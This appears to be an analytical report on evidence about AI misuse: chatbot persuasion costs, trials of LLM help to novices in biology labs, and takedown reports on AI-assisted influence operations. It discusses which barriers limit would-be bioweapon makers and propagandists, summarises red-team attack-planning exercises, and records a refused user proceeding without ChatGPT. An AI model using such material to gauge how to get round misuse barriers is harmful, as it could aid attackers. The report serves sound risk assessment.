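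### What a vote costs

Chen and colleagues' best-known result is that a chatbot wins a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. The chatbot figures are the cost of twenty conversations, which produce one lasting change of mind. A conversation cost $3.68 through the unpaid advertisement, $2.64 through the paid one and $2.39 on Prolific, which gives $74, $53 and $48 per vote. The $53 figure counts anyone who typed a single remark as having had a conversation, and requiring two remarks raises it to about $73.

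For advertising, the researchers assume that showing a video on YouTube costs 5 cents per viewer. They also recognise that bored viewers at home watch less closely than participants told to watch carefully, so they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the laboratory effect would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduces the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05 points and gives the cost of $100 per vote.

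They applied no such discount to the chatbots. The ranking depends on that choice:

| Share of the laboratory effect that survives | Advertisement, per vote | Chatbot, per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (as published) | $100 | $48–$74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48–$74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–$530 |

If advertisements keep more than about 2% of their laboratory effect, they are cheaper than any of the chatbots. If they keep 14%, the median expert's estimate, a chatbot on Prolific would have to change a third of its users' minds permanently to be as cheap. The price of 5 cents is also high. It came from campaign professionals who had bought advertising in the 2024 election, whereas Google's own figures suggest 0.3 to 0.8 cents.

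There are reasons to discount the estimated effect of advertisements heavily. Field experiments often find that campaigns have almost no effect, and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The five-week effect in the calculation also comes from the three-minute video, since the researchers tested only the immediate effect of the short advertisements. A smaller discount for chatbots is reasonable, because a person who types replies is at least paying attention, but applying no discount is hard to defend. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found the Prolific participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came from Meta, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect.

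The discount also affects how the two methods compare at scale. Under the published assumptions, showing the video to the same 130 million people would win 65,000 votes, only slightly more than the chatbot's 57,000. If the video keeps 14% of its effect, the total is 910,000. There is good evidence that advertising reaches voters more easily than chatbots do, but how many more votes this brings depends almost entirely on the discount, which 12 people had to guess.

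### Exposure times effect

The same arithmetic applies to other media. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the impact of online content depends on its effect per person and the size of its audience, and that audience size varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. The 2026 benchmark fits this pattern, since its best model in November was only 1.6 times as persuasive as its worst.

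In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much each of 13,206 links about vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated, and combined this with how many Facebook users saw each link. False stories that fact-checkers had flagged reduced that intention more per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines, such as accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination, reached far more people and reduced it by an estimated 46 times as much in total.

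Exposure explains most of the difference in impact between pieces of content, but it may be more expensive to increase than persuasiveness. Persuasiveness can also increase exposure if people share persuasive content more.

### What has changed since the recruitment test

Chen and colleagues bought their advertisements in February and March 2025, when the main chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users. By 2026, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These people need no advertisement to start a conversation, so the 0.88% uptake is a poor guide to what a chatbot that already has an audience could do. But an outside propagandist does not control what those chatbots say, and still has to find people some other way.

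Text messaging is one possible way for persuasive AI to reach an audience. American campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, and some campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI to continue the conversation when someone replies. A better model could replace the paid staff or volunteers who limited how many conversations a campaign could hold. The sender still needs phone numbers and people who will reply.

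Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues are cautious about how many people persuasive AI could reach. Platforms and messaging services check who is using them, and the researchers expect these checks to tighten as AI improves. They also doubt that many people outside a paid survey would have the kind of long conversation that made AI so persuasive.

Their latest results show the effects fading, which makes reach more important. In September 2026 they went back to the participants in their attitude experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A single conversation in spring would therefore do little for a candidate in November. The campaign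 would have to reach people close to the vote or keep them coming back, and the researchers say the effect of repeated conversations still needs to be tested.

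## Biology trials, in which researchers supply the laboratory

Researchers who test whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology supply the building, equipment and materials, just as persuasion researchers supply the audience. The biology trials can measure how people perform in a working laboratory, but not how hard it would be for them to get one.

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so very few exist. Most studies of AI and biological weapons instead ask people to answer questions or write plans at a computer, and AI has usually looked more helpful in those studies than in laboratory trials.

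### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial tested what the models could do rather than how well companies restrict them.

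All participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out which methods, machines and stocked materials to use. They could repeat a task as often as they liked but could not ask a person for help. Three of the five tasks, called "core" tasks, together modelled the making of a virus, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

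Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group had a somewhat higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was widest for keeping cells alive and growing, at which 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference, and AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. On a task that involved assembling DNA, the AI group did slightly worse, with 16% succeeding compared with 18% of those without AI.

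Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Why nine completions settle so little

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, or roughly 14 people against 31. Only nine people did, across both groups. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its completion rate to 7.8%, above that of the group without AI.

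The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. The main comparison is good evidence against a very large effect but almost none against a moderate one.

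The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that the more common successes on easier tasks could inform the estimate. The results suggest that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test they had committed to in advance.

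AI users also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 stages, and 21 of these were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people are counted at every stage and nobody reaches a later stage without passing the earlier ones. Still, like the pooled estimate, they suggest a modest benefit.

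One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the result surprised most specialists and experienced forecasters, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. Before the results, forecasters had expected 12% of novices to finish without AI and 27% with it. The second figure was far too high. But the ratio between the two, a little over twofold, is just inside the range that the pooled model allows, so it is less clear that the forecasters were wrong about how much AI helps.

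### What held the novices back

The participants had free materials and equipment already in place, yet about 94% failed to finish. A lack of tacit knowledge probably stopped them, and neither a search engine nor a chatbot could make up for it in eight weeks.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates this by re-examining the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. Rodriguez works at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also builds tests of AI models, and the analysis was a joint project with the research institute RAND. Part of the task required only choices that a participant could make at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly because their requests included the right items, but the notebooks showed that many of them then used the wrong ones.

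| Outcome on the DNA-assembly task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Made a wrong choice that ruled out success | 31 |
| Made workable choices but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people, about one in five, succeeded at the hands-on part. On the new count, 12 of 29 did, or 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, so much of what looked like clumsiness at the bench was a failure of the models' capability.

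Of the 29 people who made workable choices of materials, 12 (41%) succeeded and 17 did not. If a better model had guided all 60 people who requested materials to workable choices, and they had succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the people who had only the internet. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Both the choice of materials and the laboratory work limited success on this task, so better guidance on materials alone would still have left many people failing in the laboratory.

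Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift. They may well be right, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

How participants used the models may also have mattered. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although sending a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious way to ask for help. But participants who used AI more or uploaded more pictures did no better at growing cells, so more use of the same models might not have helped.

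The trial was not designed to test access. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against concluding that participants could have done either. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so nobody had to complete a whole project. Outside the trial, companies that sell synthetic DNA may screen an order, and a beginner would have to find somewhere to work. If one in ten would-be attackers could get past those obstacles (an invented figure), a 6% success rate would become 0.6%. The true share could be much higher or lower, and a trial that supplies the laboratory cannot measure it, however many novices take part.

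Other features of the trial made success harder than it might be in reality. Participants had 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and could not study at home or consult anyone. A determined group could take years. The number of people who try also matters more with biological weapons than with fraud, because a single success could be catastrophic. At the rate Hong and colleagues observed without AI, about six or seven of every hundred novices given such a laboratory would complete the core tasks.

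### Larger gains at a computer

The gap between people with AI and people without it is much wider on tasks that involve no physical laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a set of hard problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with AI could consult several leading models from the first half of 2025, while the others had only the internet.

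Novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate as those without it, at a little over 17% compared with about 5%. The published headline puts the increase at 4.16 times, but that number is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in each group. Active Site's 1.4-fold estimate is a ratio of success rates, so it should be compared with the three-and-a-half-fold figure. The gap between the studies is still large, though smaller than the headlines suggest.

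On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5%, and expert virologists with the internet 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while people using AI scored 25%. Even without lab work, users limited the results by asking poor questions or overriding good answers.

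On one long task, AI made no detectable difference (53% with it and 58% without). The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of the advantage of having a model because participants no longer had to search for the information. Refusals by some models and a mistake in the instructions also affected the task, so the result is only a hint that experimenters who supply an input can hide the benefit of a tool that helps people find it.

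Getting help from the models was easy, and about 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their evidence supports the claim about expertise better than the claim about tacit knowledge, because they did no laboratory work. They say that AI's effect in the laboratory is an urgent open question.

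The first studies of attack planning tested models much weaker than those of 2026. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots gave students with no scientific training worrying information within an hour, but the exercise had no comparison group. RAND then assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a model, and experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 people and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy that was not statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews this work and concludes that uplift exists but mostly affects digital tasks. The RAND and OpenAI results were reasonable grounds for calm about the models of 2023, but they are weak evidence about current ones.

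Developers' own tests in 2026 found that models helped more with planning, but that gaps persisted. In June, Anthropic published a trial of its model Claude Mythos 5 in which five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user, planned a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in obtaining materials and producing the weapon. Under scrutiny, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also says it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

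A companion exercise, on defending crops against an engineered disease, paired biologists with AI experts for 16 hours. Two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed every team that included a specialist in plant disease. Graders thought the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 later in the year, the teams with specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

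The same tests suggest that a user's knowledge still matters a lot. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. The model made serious numerical errors and understated practical obstacles until someone objected. Users who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. A novice working alone in a laboratory would have trouble noticing that a confident answer was wrong.

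Amazon's researchers got a more mixed result with people who had little training. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and specialists graded them without knowing who had used a model. The graders rated instructions in some of the AI-assisted plans as expert level, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. Plans are also the easiest part of the work to produce, and a higher grade does not show that the writer could carry out the plan.

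### What past weapons programmes suggest

Long before researchers tested chatbots, historians had argued that skill was the main obstacle to biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) drew on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and on archives from several state and terrorist programmes. She found that the programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and the ability to deal with that belonged to teams that had worked together for years and could not be transferred by written instructions. A Soviet plant that received the documentation for a weapon developed elsewhere still needed years of further work and experienced staff from the original site.

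She argues that organisation matters as much as individual talent. A programme succeeds when specialists share what they learn, but managers of a secret programme separate the teams so that nobody knows too much. Fear of discovery also makes it harder to recruit people or ask outsiders for advice.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known terrorist case. It had money, its own premises and members with scientific training, so it was much closer to having a supplied laboratory than most would-be attackers. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. Its chemical programme was more successful, and its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which draws on interviews with imprisoned former members, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues treat the difficulty of acquiring practical skill as an important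 reason the biological programme failed. They also blame the cult's hierarchy, which made it easy for leaders to start ambitious projects and hard for anyone to assess them honestly.

These cases show that money and materials are not enough, but they are weaker evidence about which skills were missing. The difference matters for AI because a good model might now provide advice that an expert could have given Aum's scientists in conversation, and might not make up for a lack of hands-on practice or of a leader willing to hear bad news. The sample is also small, and all the programmes predate modern AI. The Soviet Union eventually built a very large arsenal, so a sufficiently large organisation could overcome the barrier.

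### Is the skill barrier as high as it looks?

Another group at SecureBio thinks policymakers rely too heavily on this barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers very different things: muscle memory, judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, and knowledge that exists only in a team. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure reliably in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure nobody has documented takes years of experience. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

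The Active Site results fit this better than the low completion rate suggests. More than half the novices without AI grew cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. The participants also had only about four working weeks, near the bottom of the range Jia and colleagues give for learning to follow a whole procedure.

Their other evidence is less convincing. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022, and the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an annual competition to engineer organisms. Nearly all these people had teachers and a legitimate laboratory, which a secret attacker lacks. But the numbers do show that the skill barrier protects only against people who have never trained. Something else must limit biology graduates, such as materials, rarer kinds of judgement or,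 in almost every case, having no wish to hurt people. In its account of the trial, METR stresses that the participants were all novices, and that studying whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder.

AI coaching is most likely to help with judgement that experts could put into words. A model can explain what a disappointing result probably means and suggest what to try next. On the updated version of the virology troubleshooting test, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, while the leading model in the original study scored 44% and experts 22%. But most of the Active Site participants failed even though they already had models that outscored the experts, so a higher score on this test does not reliably predict how much a beginner will achieve.

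In interviews with 12 professional scientists who work in laboratories or in the field, *Beyond the Desk* (2026) found that most also rarely used AI during physical work. They used it now and then for planning, analysing data or writing. That could change as developers pay more attention to practical science. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks on interpreting the messy results of routine experiments. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 also includes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. A simulation can test the model's decisions, but not a beginner's ability to do the physical work.

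Automated laboratories might remove the need for a person to do the lab work by hand. Chan and colleagues describe a robot that assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by a language model, and another robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run it, so the person making the request needs much less practical skill.

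Other people still have to supply that skill. People built the Shanghai laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it, repaired equipment when it failed and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the study neither shows that a novice could do dangerous work there nor measures how much help a novice would get. With a laboratory of this kind, a beginner would be limited by access rather than skill, because its operators decide whose experiments to run.

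## Records of AI in elections and covert influence campaigns

Unlike experimenters, who pay for their audience, a real campaign has to find one. Most of what outsiders know about how AI-assisted campaigns do this comes from takedown reports, in which a company describes an abusive network it has removed. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in about two and a half years. Its first report in the series, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), covered five operations and found that the company's services had not significantly increased their audience. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI gave propagandists more text and better translations but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

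### How investigators build a takedown report

OpenAI can read what a user typed and what the model wrote back, but it can't see the accounts that post the text. Its investigators search the internet for the same text, identify the accounts that posted it, and record followers, views and replies. Sometimes another company supplies the lead, as Meta did for an operation in Africa. Meta can see the accounts that post the material but not the prompts behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that investigators matched one user's comments to posts on X and Telegram but did not learn how the text got from ChatGPT to those accounts.

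This method only finds people who use OpenAI's products. OpenAI can't see what an operator does with an open-weight model on a private computer, and other operators move between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had caught the year before. The people in these reports may also be the careless ones. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that Russian operatives had used AI to save work, which helped get them caught.

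The timing of a ban also affects how many people a campaign reaches. Nimmo said in June 2025, in a story carried by KPBS (2025), that OpenAI had mostly disrupted that year's operations early and that the operations had not reached many real people. A campaign that loses its accounts in the second week will have a small audience however good its model is. This is still a limit on distribution, but investigators impose it, so it might not hold for an operation they never find.

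Operators' claims about their own success are also weak evidence. Several of the banned users were writing reports for their bosses, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that they also claimed a fabricated story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had already linked that story to a Russian influence network called Politology, and OpenAI could not determine whether the operators belonged to Politology or were taking credit for its work.

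OpenAI is also reporting on its own product, and it benefits if readers conclude that ChatGPT made little difference. It had a different interest in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), because it was both the investigator and a target with a commercial stake in data centres. One of the two Chinese campaigns blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and accounts linked to the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI called the targeting significant, although most of the posts got little or no response.

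Journalists found and counted the planted articles from the October 2026 cases, so claims about where material appeared are fairly reliable. Claims about how much the model helped are harder to trust because they depend on prompts that only OpenAI can read.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before joining the company. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) explains that investigators can rarely measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, because they seldom know its goal and usually find it partway through. But they can observe how far a message spreads, and it cannot influence a community it never reaches. The scale therefore rates an operation by how far other people spread its message beyond the place where operators planted it.

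| Category | What has happened | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | A 2017 Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within a couple of hours |
| 2 | It spreads to new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | A pro-Chinese network ran hundreds of accounts on three platforms, and only its own accounts reacted |
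| 3 | It spreads to new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | The *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two Russian troll accounts in an article |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim about Syrian rescue workers |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Russia's 2016 theft and leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior officials resigned |

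An operation can move down the scale as well as up. The Internet Research Agency reached Category 6 in 2016, and by late 2019 it was confined almost entirely to Instagram.

The categories are based on the kind of place a message reached and indicate little about how many people saw it. A short item in a regional newspaper is enough to put an operation in Category 4, but one whose post gets a million views can still be in Category 3. A call for violence qualifies for Category 6, the highest, even if almost nobody responds. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns to one of them. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo puts the operation in Category 6 because investigators would have needed to act urgently if they had found it beforehand.

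*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need their content to go viral but has limits for those that do not depend on wide exposure. Harassment is an example, since a campaign to frighten one dissident into silence needs to reach only that person.

### One prompt, six accounts

An operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food" is the closest thing to a natural experiment on reach. It involved ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

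The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Because the same model had written all the tweets in one batch, OpenAI concluded that the difference was more likely due to follower counts than to the text being AI-generated.

The arithmetic supports this, with something left over:

followers: 600,000 / 827 ≈ 725 times as many

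views: 150,000 / 57 ≈ 2,600 times as many

If views had risen in proportion to followers, the larger account would have received about 41,000 views. It received three to four times that many. Its followers may have been more active, X may have recommended the post more widely, or the post itself may have been better.

This is not proof, for several reasons. The tweets had different wording, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random, so the operators could have given the best one to the largest account. OpenAI recorded the follower counts in January 2026, possibly some time after the tweets appeared. Some followers or views could be fake. The sample is also only six tweets, from one batch that OpenAI chose as an illustration.

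A larger problem is that every account in the comparison used the same model. The comparison is decent evidence that the account greatly affects how many people see a post, but it cannot show whether a better or worse model would have changed the result. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning texts from several models, and from human writers, to large and small accounts. Even then, view counts would measure how many people saw a post, not whether it persuaded them.

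Fish Food also had an audience before it started using ChatGPT, because Rybar had spent years building its following. A newcomer using the same prompt would have started closer to 57 views than to 150,000.

### Fake accounts and real news outlets

Most of the operations that relied on their own accounts found few readers. Some did better by getting their material into news outlets. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI has found that, among the 30 operations it has exposed, those that get content into real outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake social media accounts. The 2026 operations that OpenAI rated are consistent with this pattern.

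| Operation | Where the material appeared | Audience or reaction | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns on technology policy | Fake accounts on X | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | Social media | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | A fake think tank's website, social media and Telegram | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
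| "Fish Food" | Rybar's channels and other accounts on X and Telegram | Up to 150,000 views for one post | High 3 |
| "Trolling Stone" | Fake news pages on Facebook, and regional news sites in Argentina | Single-digit reactions on Facebook | Low 4 |
| "No Bell" | Fake news pages on Facebook, and African news sites | About 3,000 followers for the largest page | Low 4 |
| "Bogus Bylines", articles | About a dozen online outlets | Nearly 100 articles; one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
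| "Dark Clark" | Press in Peru and Poland | A response from a member of the European Parliament | 5 |

The "Trolling Stone" campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Its operators worked from several countries and included a hired contractor in Pakistan. They used ChatGPT to write articles and then comments on those articles, to make the campaign appear to have popular support. Six Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets had a few hundred followers each. Some of the articles appeared on genuine regional news sites, but OpenAI could not establish how they got there.

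The "No Bell" operation published articles for readers in Africa that praised Russia and criticised Western countries. Many carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in Norwegian research records, and the author's photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The byline appeared on 53 articles online, but three of the operation's Facebook pages had almost no followers.

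In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two further cases. The Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", used seven invented journalists to offer editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026 in small and medium-sized publications. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments, which hardly anybody noticed. Comparing these articles and comments is better than comparing different operations because the people and the tool were the same. The comparison is still imperfect because the articles and comments differ in length and polish as well as in where they appeared.

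The other case was "Dark Clark", the first operation that OpenAI had rated Category 5. Its Russian operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school did hold such an event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera supporters, according to NPR. At each stage, people unaware of the Russian operation passed the story to a new audience.

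### How much the ratings prove

The scale itself partly produces this pattern. Anything a mainstream outlet publishes qualifies for Category 4, so operations that plant articles will score higher than those that do not, even if nobody reads the articles. "Trolling Stone" ranks above "Fish Food", but a single "Fish Food" post may have had more viewers than all the articles "Trolling Stone" placed. OpenAI's findings on these cases give the size of some outlets' followings but not how many people read the articles.

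The ratings also stretch the definitions in Nimmo's 2020 paper. Its media category covered newspapers, magazines, television and radio, but not media that mainly publish online. It defined "breakout" as a message spreading beyond the place where operators plant it. An article sent directly to a news website starts there, so publication alone does not show that it spread. One of the Iranian personas posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and post without prior review by staff, so this was closer to posting on social media than to being accepted by an editor.

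Even so, the reports give some support to the idea that distribution limits misuse. Operators with the same model and access to both routes repeatedly got more response, or at least more prominent placement, when they could reach an audience that somebody else had built. Their own new pages mostly failed to attract an audience. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI or the outlets published readership figures.

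It is less clear how much the model helped get articles accepted. Linvill told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranian operators, because it helped them write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Linvill thinks this would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years earlier. If so, greater capability made distribution easier. Editors decide partly by reading the text, so better writing can help an operation reach their readers, whereas good grammar alone does not get a fake account followers on X.

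That argument calls for caution, because propagandists planted stories in the press before language models existed. One Iranian fake about Qatar's World Cup preparations briefly got into a Reuters report. OpenAI says the two October operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Nobody has published how many pitches the fake journalists sent, or what share editors accepted before and after the operators started using ChatGPT. A rise in the share accepted would be direct evidence for Linvill's view, while a rise in pitches with no change in that share would mean that AI had saved labour.

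"Dark Clark" used AI for very little of its public material. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content, and they mainly used them to write internal reports. They generated some forged documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But the operation also ran a research centre that paid salaries to people in Latin America and published more than 60 articles. Lautman says that many of the articles contained original research, and the employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operation with the highest rating therefore depended heavily on money, local staff and deception by email. This makes it a poor test of what AI can do, but it shows that an operation's claims can spread widely with little help from AI.

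The fake think tank that OpenAI exposed two months earlier had less success. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and listed famous academics among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to those experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT wrote posts to promote the site, but few people saw them. The institute's respectable appearance had not brought it an audience by the time OpenAI banned the accounts, though OpenAI thought the operators might have expanded it later.

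### A campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI took this as a sign that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

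Investigators then found posts online that matched the report, including some with a rare hashtag it mentioned. Almost nobody had seen them. The most-viewed video on a YouTube channel that used the hashtag had four views, and the most-viewed image they found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user's report said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the investigators probably saw only part of the campaign.

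The campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, which suggests that ChatGPT's help was not essential. Experienced officials could presumably write a plan themselves, though nobody knows whether one from ChatGPT would have worked better. The campaign may still have depended on other AI tools. Four of the five cartoons on one Pixiv account were labeled as AI-generated, and the user's other reports described teams working with DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models.

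The wider effort, which the user called "cyber special operations", had plenty of labour. One report that the user drafted put the number of operators in a single province at 300. Another recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, with fewer than 150 posts (under 0.3%) receiving over 300 shares or comments. This low figure is believable because it is unflattering to the operation, and it fits what investigators could see. More text would have done little to help a unit whose existing posts drew so little engagement.

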